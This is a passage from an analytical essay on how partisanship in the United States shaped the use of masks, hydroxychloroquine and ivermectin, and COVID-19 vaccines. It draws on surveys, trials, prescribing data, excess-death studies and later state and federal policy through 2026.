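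Other surveys only partly confirm the narrowing. In Canes-Wrone and colleagues' panel, the gap widened in May and June 2020 and then fell back to around its first level or below, which broadly fits Konechni's result. *Partisanship Unmasked?* (Carey, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) compares a survey run from 25 June to 12 July with one that began on 28 July. Between the two, the share of people wearing masks most or all of the time rose from 89% to 93% among Democrats and from 56% to 60% among Republicans, so the gap stayed at 33 points. Some of the change may already have happened during the first survey. Trump's endorsement probably got more Republicans to wear masks, but 40% is one panel's estimate and the true figure could well be lower.

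Milosh and colleagues measured a faster reaction on Twitter. The first post confirming that Trump was wearing a mask at Walter Reed appeared at 4.34 p.m., and within about five minutes the number of posts about masks had jumped by 2.13 standard deviations. The wording of the posts also became more positive, by 0.94 standard deviations. The endorsement on 20 July had similar effects. These results need not contradict Konechni's finding on beliefs, because the posts came from anyone writing in English, in any country and of any party, and a program scored their tone by counting positive and negative words. The posts show that Trump could draw attention to masks within minutes, but they are poor evidence that any Republicans came to see masks more favourably.

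Trump's support for masks did not last. By September he was mocking Biden for how often he wore one, and in October, when he returned from hospital with COVID-19, he took off his own mask on the White House balcony for the cameras. His later endorsements of the vaccines were also intermittent.

### Neighbours as well as leaders

*Local Norms, Political Partisanship, and Pandemic Response* (2023) reports a June 2020 survey that asked 2,404 adults whether their friends, family and other people in their community supported distancing and masks. The answers predicted people's own precautions better than party did. Democrats and Republicans behaved very differently where they thought their community opposed precautions, but much more alike where they thought it strongly supported them. Independents acted like Republicans in the first case and like Democrats in the second.

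Much of the causation could run the other way, because people choose their friends and tend to assume that others behave as they do. The researchers therefore checked the answers against Google's location data and found that people perceived more local support for precautions in counties where visits to shops and restaurants had fallen further. In spring 2021 they also ran an experiment, telling a random group of people that a majority in every state, including their own, wore masks most or all of the time. This raised people's intention to wear a mask by about 12% of a standard deviation, a small but real effect for a single sentence. The effect was 50% larger in states with low mask use, where it increased both Republicans' intention to wear masks and their support for a mandate.

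Carey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 2,982 people in July and August 2020. They told some people that 74% of Americans regularly wore masks, told others the figure for Democrats (89%) or for Republicans (56%), and gave a control group no figure. Only the national figure clearly raised people's intention to wear a mask, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Telling people about their own party had no detectable effect, which is surprising if people wore or refused masks mainly to show party loyalty. But 56% is also much less impressive than 74%, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the number. The national figure also made people rate masks as more effective, whereas Trump's endorsement apparently did not.

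The partisan meaning of masks also distorted people's view of the other side. In the same survey, Democrats guessed that 45% of Republicans regularly wore masks, when about 60% said they did. People who loudly refused masks in shops and at protests were easier to notice and made better television than the majority of Republicans who wore them. That month, *Revisiting the Mask Debate* (Bennett, 2020), written for a polling project that advises advocates, reported that voters increasingly "identify as pro-mask", as if wearing a mask were a political affiliation.

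### Masks after the vaccines

The partisan gap in mask-wearing widened in 2021, even though a vaccinated person had less medical reason to wear a mask. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that both parties moved away from independents, in opposite directions. After their first dose, Republicans became about 7 points less likely to have worn a mask in the past week, and Democrats about 10 points more likely, compared with people who had not yet had a dose.

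The rise among Democrats is hard to explain by health alone, especially as the CDC said in May 2021 that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most places. The rise may be partly an artefact, because vaccinated Democrats went out more and so had more occasions to wear a mask. It disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out people who never got vaccinated. Some Democrats were also protecting children too young for the vaccine. But even if Democrats' habits stayed the same, they were keeping up a precaution that the CDC had relaxed for them. By then masks had become a sign of political identity for both parties, and Democrats were as reluctant to stop wearing them on official advice as Republicans had been to start.

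### Evidence on whether masks work

By July 2020, the gap in belief among California's voters had reached 39 points, but nobody had published a randomized trial of public mask-wearing against COVID-19, so neither side can have based its view of masks on one.

The first trial, from Denmark, appeared in November 2020. Among about 6,000 people, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic infections by about 9%. In January 2023 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled these results with older trials, mostly on influenza, and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to how many people get a flu-like or COVID-like illness. Conservative commentators took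 this as proof that masks had failed, and the review's lead author, Tom Jefferson, said much the same in an interview. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, objected that the trials had tested efforts to promote masks, that many participants had not worn them, and that the results were inconclusive. She was right about what the trials measured, but a mandate is also an effort to promote masks, so the review does bear on whether mandates were worth it. Health officials had also promised far more than a modest benefit. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine.

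In Carey and colleagues' survey, people used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of the statement that masks effectively prevent the spread of the virus. Democrats averaged 3.8, close to complete certainty, and Republicans averaged 3.0. Given what the trials later found, the Republican average was arguably more reasonable, although it includes many people who thought masks did nothing.

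## Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin

Drugs are much easier to test than masks because researchers can give a drug to one random group of patients, withhold it from another, and compare what happens. By June 2020, large trials had clearly shown that hydroxychloroquine had no meaningful benefit for hospital patients. In 2022, large trials showed the same for ivermectin in people ill at home. By then many Republicans and Democrats had taken sides on both drugs, and the results did not end the argument.

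### Hydroxychloroquine and the retracted Lancet paper

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Early hopes that it could treat COVID-19 came from laboratory work and from a French study of 42 patients, published in March 2020, which reported that the virus cleared faster in treated patients. The study was not randomized, and its results left out six treated patients, including one who had died and three who had gone into intensive care. The journal retracted the study in December 2024.

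On 19 March 2020 Trump told reporters that hydroxychloroquine had shown very encouraging early results. Two days later he wrote that the drug, combined with an antibiotic, could be one of the biggest game changers in the history of medicine. On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency authorization that let hospitals give it to COVID-19 patients who could not join a trial. Such an authorization requires only that a product may be effective, a much lower standard than for normal approval, but many people must have taken this as a government endorsement.

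On 22 May The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a study of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial within days. Outside researchers soon noticed impossible figures, including more COVID-19 deaths in the Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded in total. Surgisphere, the small American company that supplied the data, refused to let auditors see it, and three of the paper's four authors retracted it on 4 June.

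The next day, the leaders of RECOVERY, a British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. In the final figures, 27.0% of the patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those who received only the usual care. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out any substantial benefit. The FDA withdrew its authorization on 15 June. People who already suspected that scientists were trying to discredit the drug had just seen one unfavorable study retracted, and they could easily have dismissed RECOVERY as another of the same kind.

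Supporters replied that RECOVERY had treated people too late, a fair objection that other researchers tested. In an American trial of 821 people recently exposed to the virus, 11.8% of those given hydroxychloroquine fell ill, compared with 14.3% of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2024, COPCOV, a prevention trial with 4,652 participants, reported rates of 10.3% and 12.2%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A small preventive effect is still possible, but nothing close to what Trump had described.

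### Ivermectin: a withdrawn preprint and the later trials

Ivermectin treats parasitic worms, lice and scabies in people, and farmers use it on livestock. On 3 April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it stopped the virus in cell cultures, at concentrations far above those a normal dose produces in the body. On 13 November Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted what seemed to be much stronger evidence, a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) reporting that ivermectin was about 90% effective in a clinical trial. On 8 December Pierre Kory, a critical care doctor, promoted the drug at a widely publicized Senate hearing.

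In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found that the preprint contained copied text and that its data listed some patients as having died before the trial began. Other researchers found what looked like duplicated patients. The site hosting the preprint withdrew it that month, eight months after it appeared. By then other scientists had included it in pooled analyses. One of the best known of these no longer showed a survival benefit once it excluded the unreliable studies.

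The trials that followed were much larger than most of the early ones.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY (hydroxychloroquine, British hospitals) | 4,716 | Died within 28 days | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| TOGETHER (ivermectin, Brazil) | 1,358 | Admitted to hospital or kept in emergency care for over six hours | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6 (ivermectin for three days, United States) | 1,591 | Median time to recovery | 12 days | 13 days |
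| ACTIV-6 (higher dose for six days) | 1,206 | Median time to recovery | 11 days | 11 days |

None of the small differences in favour of ivermectin was statistically convincing. Supporters of the drug said TOGETHER used too low a dose and started it too late. But the second ACTIV-6 trial used a higher dose for twice as long, and in TOGETHER the patients who started within three days of their first symptoms did no better than the rest.

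### Prescriptions and the county vote

The best evidence that politics affected the use of these drugs is a study by Michael Barnett, Marema Gaye and co-authors, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2022. They used insurance records from 2019 and 2020 for 18.6 million adults and sorted counties into four groups by the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. They counted only prescriptions for patients who had not filled one in the previous six months, according to *Predicting ivermectin and hydroxychloquine use by political affiliation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), a blog post that quotes the study at length. They also tracked two control drugs, methotrexate and albendazole, which have similar medical uses but which nobody was promoting for COVID-19. If people in Republican counties had simply begun seeing their doctors more often, prescriptions for the control drugs should have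 risen there too.

In 2019, prescribing of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin was unrelated to a county's Republican vote share, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Political affiliation may have swayed prescribing of ineffective COVID drugs* (2022). After June 2020, doctors prescribed significantly more hydroxychloroquine in the most Republican counties than in the least Republican ones. The gap for ivermectin was larger. By December 2020, ivermectin prescribing in the most Republican counties was 964% above the overall 2019 level.

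Before the FDA withdrew its authorization for hydroxychloroquine, new prescriptions were more common in less Republican counties, some of which had the worst early outbreaks. This suggests that the partisan gap opened after officials turned against the drug, not when Trump first praised it.

By contrast, Madanay, McDevitt and Ubel (2022), in *Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*, compared 205 media markets before and after 19 March 2020 and found that prescriptions rose sharply everywhere, but more where Trump had done better in 2016. Each extra percentage point of Trump's vote share was associated with 0.013 more prescriptions a week per 100,000 people. Two markets 20 points apart would differ by about 0.26, roughly half the normal rate before the endorsement. The data run to the end of July, so some of the gap may come from the weeks after the FDA's reversal. Trump's endorsement probably had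 some partisan effect from the start, but its size in March and April is uncertain.

Presidential cues explain ivermectin's rise in 2020 less well, because Trump had little to do with it. The cues came from a few doctors, politicians who gave them a platform, and sympathetic media.

County figures cannot show whether patients or doctors wanted the drugs, and they can make use of the drugs look more common than it was. *Misinformation, Trust, and Use of Ivermectin and Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19* reports on a survey that included 13,438 adults who had caught the virus, about 6% of whom had taken either drug. Even if everyone who took the drugs had been Republican, most infected Republicans would have taken neither.

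### Why the belief outlasted the trials

Levin and colleagues tested whether people judged a trial differently once they knew which drug it was about. In spring 2022 they gave critical care physicians and members of the public a summary of TOGETHER's results. The summary called the drug ivermectin for a random half of readers and "GL-22" for the rest. When it named ivermectin, readers who were more conservative rated the same evidence as less informative and less rigorous, and its authors as more likely to be biased. The results for physicians alone were inconclusive.

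This is not necessarily irrational. Someone with good reason to think that a drug works should be somewhat suspicious of a trial that finds otherwise. But that only moves the question back to where the earlier belief came from, and for many people part of the answer was probably television. Where a preference for Fox News predicted people's views, taking cable news preferences into account reduced the estimated effect of ideology by 28% on average. (Some people may have chosen Fox because of views they already held.)

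In the same study, conservative physicians were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give hydroxychloroquine to a hypothetical patient with severe COVID-19. Liberal and moderate physicians mostly agreed with each other. Because doctors disagreed along these lines, a patient who wanted one of the drugs could find a qualified doctor who sincerely recommended it.

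In the survey of infected adults, people who had taken either drug were also more likely to distrust doctors and scientists and to believe conspiracy theories. An FDA warning would do little to persuade someone who thinks the agency is corrupt, and might even make the drug more appealing.

The FDA then made this worse. On 21 August 2021, after reports that people were taking veterinary ivermectin, it posted: "You are not a horse. You are not a cow. Seriously, y'all. Stop it." The FDA was warning about a real danger. Even Paul Marik, a prominent supporter of ivermectin, told Tennessee lawmakers the next year that people were buying it from farm stores. But many others were taking human tablets prescribed by a doctor, and the FDA was mocking them too. The National Institutes of Health, the government's own medical research agency, said at the time that there was not enough evidence to recommend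 for or against ivermectin.

Marik and two other doctors sued the FDA in 2022, arguing that it had no authority to give medical advice. The agency settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing and deleted the post, according to KFF Health News' *Tennessee Pharmacies Sell Potent Ivermectin*. The settlement did not address whether ivermectin treats COVID-19, but supporters celebrated it as a vindication.

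Ridicule of this kind can turn a drug into an identity marker, since using it becomes a way to defy the people who are laughing. It's hard to measure how often that happened, but some politicians clearly enjoyed the association. Little Village reported that during a debate on ivermectin in March 2026, the Iowa Republican Jeff Shipley posted a photograph of himself holding a box of horse paste. The ridicule also didn't work on people who knew the drug from farming. MaryJo Perry, who keeps cattle in Mississippi, saw its use in animals as a reason to trust it, telling NPR that "we've been using it on the farm for 40 years" (WGCU, *Ivermectin is making a post-pandemic comeback, among cancer patients*, 2026).

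Kory came to regret the conflict he had helped create. KFF Health News quotes him as saying that both the patients who demanded the drug and the doctors whose employers forbade it were "trapped". By then Republican officials had begun supporting the drug's use, and Montana's attorney general had sent a state trooper to a hospital in a dispute over a patient's treatment.

### The supporters' best case

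Supporters of these drugs have a better case than critics usually admit. In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for a disease that was killing their patients. Both drugs were cheap, and doctors had decades of experience with them at ordinary doses. No company stood to make much money from testing them. Then one of the world's most respected journals published an alarming study based on data nobody could verify, and health authorities interrupted trials because of it.

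The early uncertainty was a good reason to test the drugs, and perhaps to offer them to some very ill patients, but it did not justify telling the public that they worked. Handing out a drug widely outside trials also makes it harder to find out whether the drug works. The RECOVERY trial produced a result on hydroxychloroquine in about ten weeks because British hospitals assigned the treatment at random.

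The quick adoption of dexamethasone, an old and inexpensive steroid, is evidence against the idea that the medical establishment rejected these drugs because they were cheap. The RECOVERY trial, which had already found that hydroxychloroquine didn't work, also tested dexamethasone. On 16 June 2020, the day after the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization, the trial's leaders announced that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals around the world adopted it almost at once.

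The Surgisphere affair is the strongest part of the supporters' case. They were right that the paper was worthless and that it helped spread an exaggerated fear of hydroxychloroquine. But mainstream researchers exposed it within two weeks, and the RECOVERY trial did not use its data. Unreliable data in the Elgazzar preprint helped the case for ivermectin, and for longer. Surgisphere's data had also appeared in an April 2020 preprint that claimed ivermectin greatly reduced deaths.

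### State laws on ivermectin without a prescription

Ivermectin prescriptions were declining by 2023 but rose again in 2024 and 2025, the researcher John Mafi told Michigan Public (2026), and many of the new users have cancer. Mafi's team found a sharp increase after January 2025, when the actor Mel Gibson claimed on Joe Rogan's podcast that ivermectin and other drugs had cured three friends of advanced cancer. There is no good evidence that ivermectin treats cancer. If people had valued the drug only for COVID-19, demand should have faded with the emergency. Its use for other diseases suggests that it had come to stand for something else, such as independence from official medicine.

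Republican legislatures have meanwhile made ivermectin easier to buy. Tennessee acted first, in 2022, by letting pharmacies sell it under a blanket prescription from a cooperating doctor. Arkansas, Idaho, Louisiana and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. Idaho's goes further and requires neither a prescription nor a consultation (Idaho Board of Pharmacy, 2025). The Texas law protects pharmacists who act prudently from lawsuits and professional discipline (West, *Ivermectin Can Now Be Dispensed in Texas Without Physician Prescription*).

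Iowa followed on 20 May 2026. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary, attended the signing (Iowa Public Radio, *Reynolds signs Iowa 'MAHA' law with Robert F. Kennedy Jr*, 2026). Only six Republicans in the Iowa House had voted against the bill (Bleeding Heartland, *Only six Iowa House Republicans voted against over-the-counter ivermectin*, 2026). Ohio's Senate approved its own bill on 18 November 2026, mostly along party lines (Kasler, *Senate approves allowing Ohioans to get ivermectin without prescription*, 2026).

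Legislators may vote for these laws without believing that ivermectin cures COVID-19. Kennedy defended the Texas law as a matter of choice. John Bucy, a Texas Democrat who opposed it, also said he believed in medical freedom for adults, but he wanted better labelling and protection for children, according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill making ivermectin an over-the-counter drug signed by Gov. Greg Abbott* (2025). Republicans have not been unanimous. Ohio's Republican-controlled House voted down a bill on off-label prescribing in December 2024, according to WYSU's *Ohio House kills off-label prescriptions proposal at final stage* (2024), and a Utah bill failed in 2026.

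Some of the laws may have little practical effect. Langford (2026) reported in *Three Texas health priorities have hit roadblocks* that the Texas law was still held up in rulemaking in June 2026. Will Humble of the Arizona Public Health Association called an Arizona bill "performative", partly because he doubted that national pharmacy chains would stock ivermectin (Axios, *Arizona bill would let people buy ivermectin without a prescription*, 2026).

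KFF Health News found dozens of pharmacies selling concentrated ivermectin under Tennessee's 2022 law, in one case pills up to 21 times as strong as a standard tablet for nearly $19 each. The state's poison centre took more than 60 calls about possible ivermectin poisoning in 2025, the most since 2021. Richard Briggs, a surgeon and the only Republican legislator to vote against the law, plans to propose tighter rules in 2027 but expects trouble persuading his colleagues.

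## COVID-19 vaccines after Operation Warp Speed

By September 2021, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, according to KFF figures in The Washington Times (2021). One might have expected Republicans to have the higher rate, since Trump's administration had spent billions of dollars on the vaccines, and hydroxychloroquine prescriptions had risen in Republican counties when he had only praised that drug. The puzzle concerns the large minority of Republicans who remained unvaccinated, but KFF's *Unvaccinated Adults are Now More Than Three Times as Likely to Lean* (2021) reported that party predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or insurance did.

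### Doubts before the 2020 election

Operation Warp Speed aimed to have the first doses of an effective vaccine ready by January 2021. Companies normally wait for trial results before manufacturing a vaccine in bulk, because most candidates fail. The government took over that risk by backing several candidates at once and ordering doses before anyone knew which would work. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development in addition to orders for doses. Pfizer's only support from the US government was an advance order of 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Much of the time saved came from manufacturing vaccines while they were still being tested, and the trials were still large, with about 44,000 participants in Pfizer's.

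Trump talked about the programme as if the election on 3 November were its deadline. In early September he said a vaccine might arrive before "a very special day", and the CDC had already asked states to be ready to distribute one by 1 November. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said in October that she would be first in line if doctors recommended a vaccine but would not take one on Trump's word. Her condition was reasonable, but many viewers must have remembered only the refusal. New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, promised that the state would do its own review of any federally approved vaccine.

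Pew Research Center found that willingness to get vaccinated fell between May and September 2020, from 79% to 58% among Democrats and from 65% to 44% among Republicans. Gallup's poll in late September put Democrats at 53%, down about 25 points in a month, and Republicans at 49%. Both polls show serious doubts among Democrats, but in Pew's, willingness fell just as much among Republicans, by 21 points. A researcher who surveyed 4,998 people in five rounds between April and December wrote in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) that partisans' intentions were volatile and shifted as party leaders disagreed about vaccines.

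*Endorsements vs. information* describes an experiment in October 2020, a month before the election, that tested how Trump's endorsement affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. About two-thirds of the control group intended to get the vaccine. Reading that Trump endorsed it cut intentions by more than 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Fauci raised intentions by 5.5 points and worked about equally well in both parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's offset the negative effect of Trump's.

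Pfizer announced on 9 November, six days after the election, that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding the news back. The suspicion had some basis. Pfizer had planned a first analysis after 32 infections among its volunteers, but in late October it paused testing samples while it discussed a later analysis with the FDA. The health news site STAT reported that the original plan would probably have given a result in October. But the FDA also wanted about two months of safety data, which Pfizer did not have until later in November, so an earlier result would not have made the vaccine available before the election. It might still have changed some votes, and Trump's supporters had reason to resent the timing.

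### How the gap opened

| Date | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 (Pew) | Would get a vaccine | 79% | 65% | 14 |
| September 2020 (Pew) | Would get a vaccine | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| November 2020 (Pew) | Would get a vaccine | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| February 2021 (Pew) | Would get one or already had a dose | 83% | 56% | 27 |
| September 2021 (KFF) | Had at least one dose | 90% | 58% | 32 |

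The last row measures behaviour while the others measure intention, so they are not strictly comparable. Republican willingness to be vaccinated rose slightly between November and February, across the change of president, which rules out the popular account that Republicans liked the vaccine until Biden took charge of it. Democratic willingness rose more than twice as much. The gap grew because Democrats got over their doubts once the trial results were in and Trump was leaving, while many Republicans remained doubtful.

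The shortage of vaccines at first hid the partisan difference in uptake. In April 2021, when many people were still waiting for an appointment, 22.8% of residents were vaccinated in counties that voted for Biden and 20.6% in those that voted for Trump, according to KFF figures reported by Truthout. By 6 July, when any adult could walk into a pharmacy and get a dose, the figures were 46.7% and 35.0%, so the gap had grown from 2.2 points to 11.7 in under three months. Racial gaps, which had worried health officials most at the start of the year, had nearly closed by September. In October, Republicans and independents who lean Republican made up 41% of adults and 60% of the unvaccinated.

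### Why so many Republicans refused

Only half of Republicans wanted the vaccine in November 2020, when Trump was still president and was claiming credit for it. Dislike of the people promoting it later can't explain how Republican doubts began, but it can help explain why they lasted. By spring 2021, the most prominent people asking Americans to get vaccinated were Biden, Fauci and Democratic governors. Biden had received a first dose on live television in December. Trump got vaccinated privately at the White House in January, and the public learned of it only in March. That July, nearly two-thirds of Republicans opposed Biden's plan to send vaccine promoters door to door, The Washington Times reported.

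Republicans also thought the virus was less dangerous than Democrats did. In Allcott and colleagues' survey of April 2020, they already rated their chance of infection lower, and someone who expects a mild illness has little reason to accept even a small risk from a new vaccine. The age pattern supports this explanation, because most people over 65, the group in the most danger, got vaccinated regardless of party. The explanation overlaps with party cues, though, since Trump and Hannity had both played down the danger.

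Some of the distrust predates the pandemic. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* reports that Trump voters were more wary of vaccines than other voters in a survey of 518 voters after the 2016 election. The difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In a second study, reading Trump's old anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant. Both studies used convenience samples, so they are weak evidence about Republicans in general. In May and June 2020, months before a COVID-19 vaccine was available, the survey in *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?* also found that party was strongly associated with vaccine intentions.

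Conservative media probably widened the gap. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Matteo Pinna, Léo Picard and Christoph Goessmann, 2022) used the fact that Fox News has a lower channel number in some places, which brings it more viewers for reasons unrelated to local politics. Places where a lower channel number increased Fox viewing had lower vaccination rates from about May 2021. The paper found no similar effect for CNN or MSNBC.

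Officials helped the sceptics by promising too much. Biden said in July 2021 that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, as the Delta variant was infecting many of them. In a KFF poll that September, reported by Fortune (2021), more than 39% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats took such infections as evidence that the vaccines weren't working. Most people in both parties gave the better answer, that vaccinated people were less likely to become seriously ill.

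Mandates came too late to have opened the gap, since most of it was already there when Biden announced the rule for large employers.

Republicans were probably more reluctant to get vaccinated at the start of 2021 because they feared the virus less and trusted health officials less. The new messengers and hostile broadcasts then kept many of them from changing their minds the way Democrats had.

### Experiments with Republican endorsements

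If party cues sustained the gap, endorsements from Republican leaders should have narrowed it. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, a PNAS paper by Sophia Pink and co-authors, tested this in spring 2021. It randomly assigned 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to see an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders, including Trump, an endorsement by Democratic leaders, including Biden, or something unrelated. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than the control group. The Democratic endorsement made people less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

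*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. A video of Trump endorsing the vaccine made them 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get vaccinated. A video of a public health expert presenting facts had no clear effect. The estimate for the Trump video was barely statistically significant, however, and *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which endorsements from Trump and from the World Health Organization did not change Republicans' intentions.

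It is also easy to say "yes" to a researcher without then getting vaccinated. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counted vaccinations instead. There was good reason to use Trump as the messenger. In a survey from August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's.

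Their 27-second video ad opened with an anchor at a local Fox station in Utah reporting that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated. It then cut to Trump on Fox News, telling Maria Bartiromo that he would recommend the vaccine to people who didn't want it, many of whom had voted for him. The researchers took counties where fewer than half the residents were vaccinated and randomly assigned 1,014 of them to receive the ad on YouTube, starting on 14 October 2021. They spent just under $100,000 and reached about 6 million people. YouTube's software placed the ad most often on Fox News's channel.

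The average county that received the ad recorded about 103 extra first doses, or roughly 104,000 across all those counties, at about a dollar each. If that estimate holds, the ad was much cheaper than a cash payment in Sweden, which had cost about $24 for each extra vaccination.

But the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer doses per county to about 260 more. The reported p-value of 0.097 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that the ad could only help, even though the October 2020 experiment had shown that a Trump endorsement could put people off. The result was no longer significant when larger counties were given more weight. The estimate also implies that nearly 2% of the people who saw the ad got vaccinated because of it, although only about 12% of viewings lasted to the end. Advertisements rarely change behaviour that much, so the true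 effect is probably smaller. Larsen and colleagues also ran no comparison ad without Trump, and they acknowledge that an ordinary vaccine ad might have done equally well.

### The crowds that booed

On 21 August 2021, at a rally in Cullman, Alabama, Trump told supporters that he recommended the vaccine and had taken it himself. Some of them booed, and he immediately added that they had their freedoms. In December he told an audience in Dallas that he had also had a booster, and some people booed again.

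A few loud people at a rally do not represent Republican voters as a whole. Rallies attract Trump's most committed supporters, and by late 2021 most of the Republicans he could easily persuade had presumably been vaccinated. Still, one would expect his most committed supporters to be the most likely to follow his advice. Larsen and colleagues' data also suggest resistance among his strongest supporters, since the ad apparently worked better in counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote than in more strongly Republican ones.

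Pressure from neighbours may be part of the reason. In July 2021 a doctor in West Plains, Missouri, said some patients were coming in disguise or asking for private appointments so that friends and relatives would not find out they had been vaccinated. Even if a Trump endorsement reassured these patients, it could not make their neighbours approve.

The boos probably influenced Trump more than his endorsement influenced the people booing. He mentioned the vaccines less over time, and in 2023 he told Fox News that they were not a great subject for a Republican. His endorsement of masks had probably met less resistance because Republicans had been hearing mixed messages about them for only three months. By August 2021 they had been hearing doubts about the vaccine for about a year, and one sentence in a long speech was a weak cue to go against their party's prevailing view.

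### Excess deaths by party

Republican counties had higher COVID-19 death rates than Democratic ones in 2021, but they also tend to be older and more rural. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) therefore compares individuals. It links 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records. It uses the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to calculate how many people of each party, age group and county would normally have died in each week of the pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that number.

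Until the end of March 2021, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates, at 19.4% and 18.8%. From April to December, when all adults could get vaccinated, the rate was 25.8% for Republicans and 18.1% for Democrats. Adjusted for age and state, the difference was 7.7 percentage points. It was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in counties with the highest rates.

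The timing is hard to explain without vaccines. If Republicans just had worse health or insurance, they should have died at higher rates in the first year too. But Wallace and colleagues did not know who was vaccinated or what anyone died of. Some other difference could have begun to matter only with the Delta variant, and Republicans were taking fewer other precautions. A county study, *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, found that Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties between October 2020 and February 2021, when few people could get a vaccine. In Ohio and Florida, though, there was no such gap between individual Republican and Democratic voters in the first year.

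The results also varied by state and age. Nearly all of the difference came from Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant over the pandemic as a whole. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had a higher excess death rate than Republicans. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points, and the estimate fell by a quarter before publication. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* found that political ideology consistently predicted mortality only after 2020, which may have causes besides COVID-19.

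Trials and later studies showed that the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of death, and far more Republicans than Democrats went without them, so the partisan gap in vaccination very likely led to some deaths. But data from two states, one of which shows little difference, are not enough to estimate how many Republicans died nationwide because of that gap.

### Federal vaccine policy in 2025 and 2026

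When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, to lead the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to Fortune (2025), the FDA said in May that it would limit approval of seasonal COVID-19 shots to older people and others at high risk until companies supplied more data on everyone else. The narrower approvals followed in August, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. limits who is eligible for COVID shots* (2025). Several European countries already offered the shots mainly to similar groups, so the policy was not extreme in itself. But Americans under 65 who wanted a dose could no longer be sure that they qualified or that their insurance would pay.

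The administration also turned against mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. These shots carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a piece of the virus, and manufacturers can redesign them quickly when a virus changes. In May 2025 HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million, at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an agency that had helped fund Operation Warp Speed. HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not target other uses of mRNA.

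Kennedy justified the cancellations by saying that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". Their protection against infection does fade within months, but their protection against severe illness lasts longer. Speed also matters most in a new pandemic, and some of the cancelled projects were meant to prepare for one. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) noted that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, and that Trump had once called the vaccines a "modern-day miracle".

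In a September 2025 post, Trump himself demanded that drug companies prove the COVID-19 vaccines had worked, and wrote that he hoped Operation Warp Speed had been as brilliant as people said (Cancryn, *Trump raises fresh questions about Covid-19 vaccines*, CNN). The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* welcomed the call for more data and set out the evidence that the vaccines had worked.

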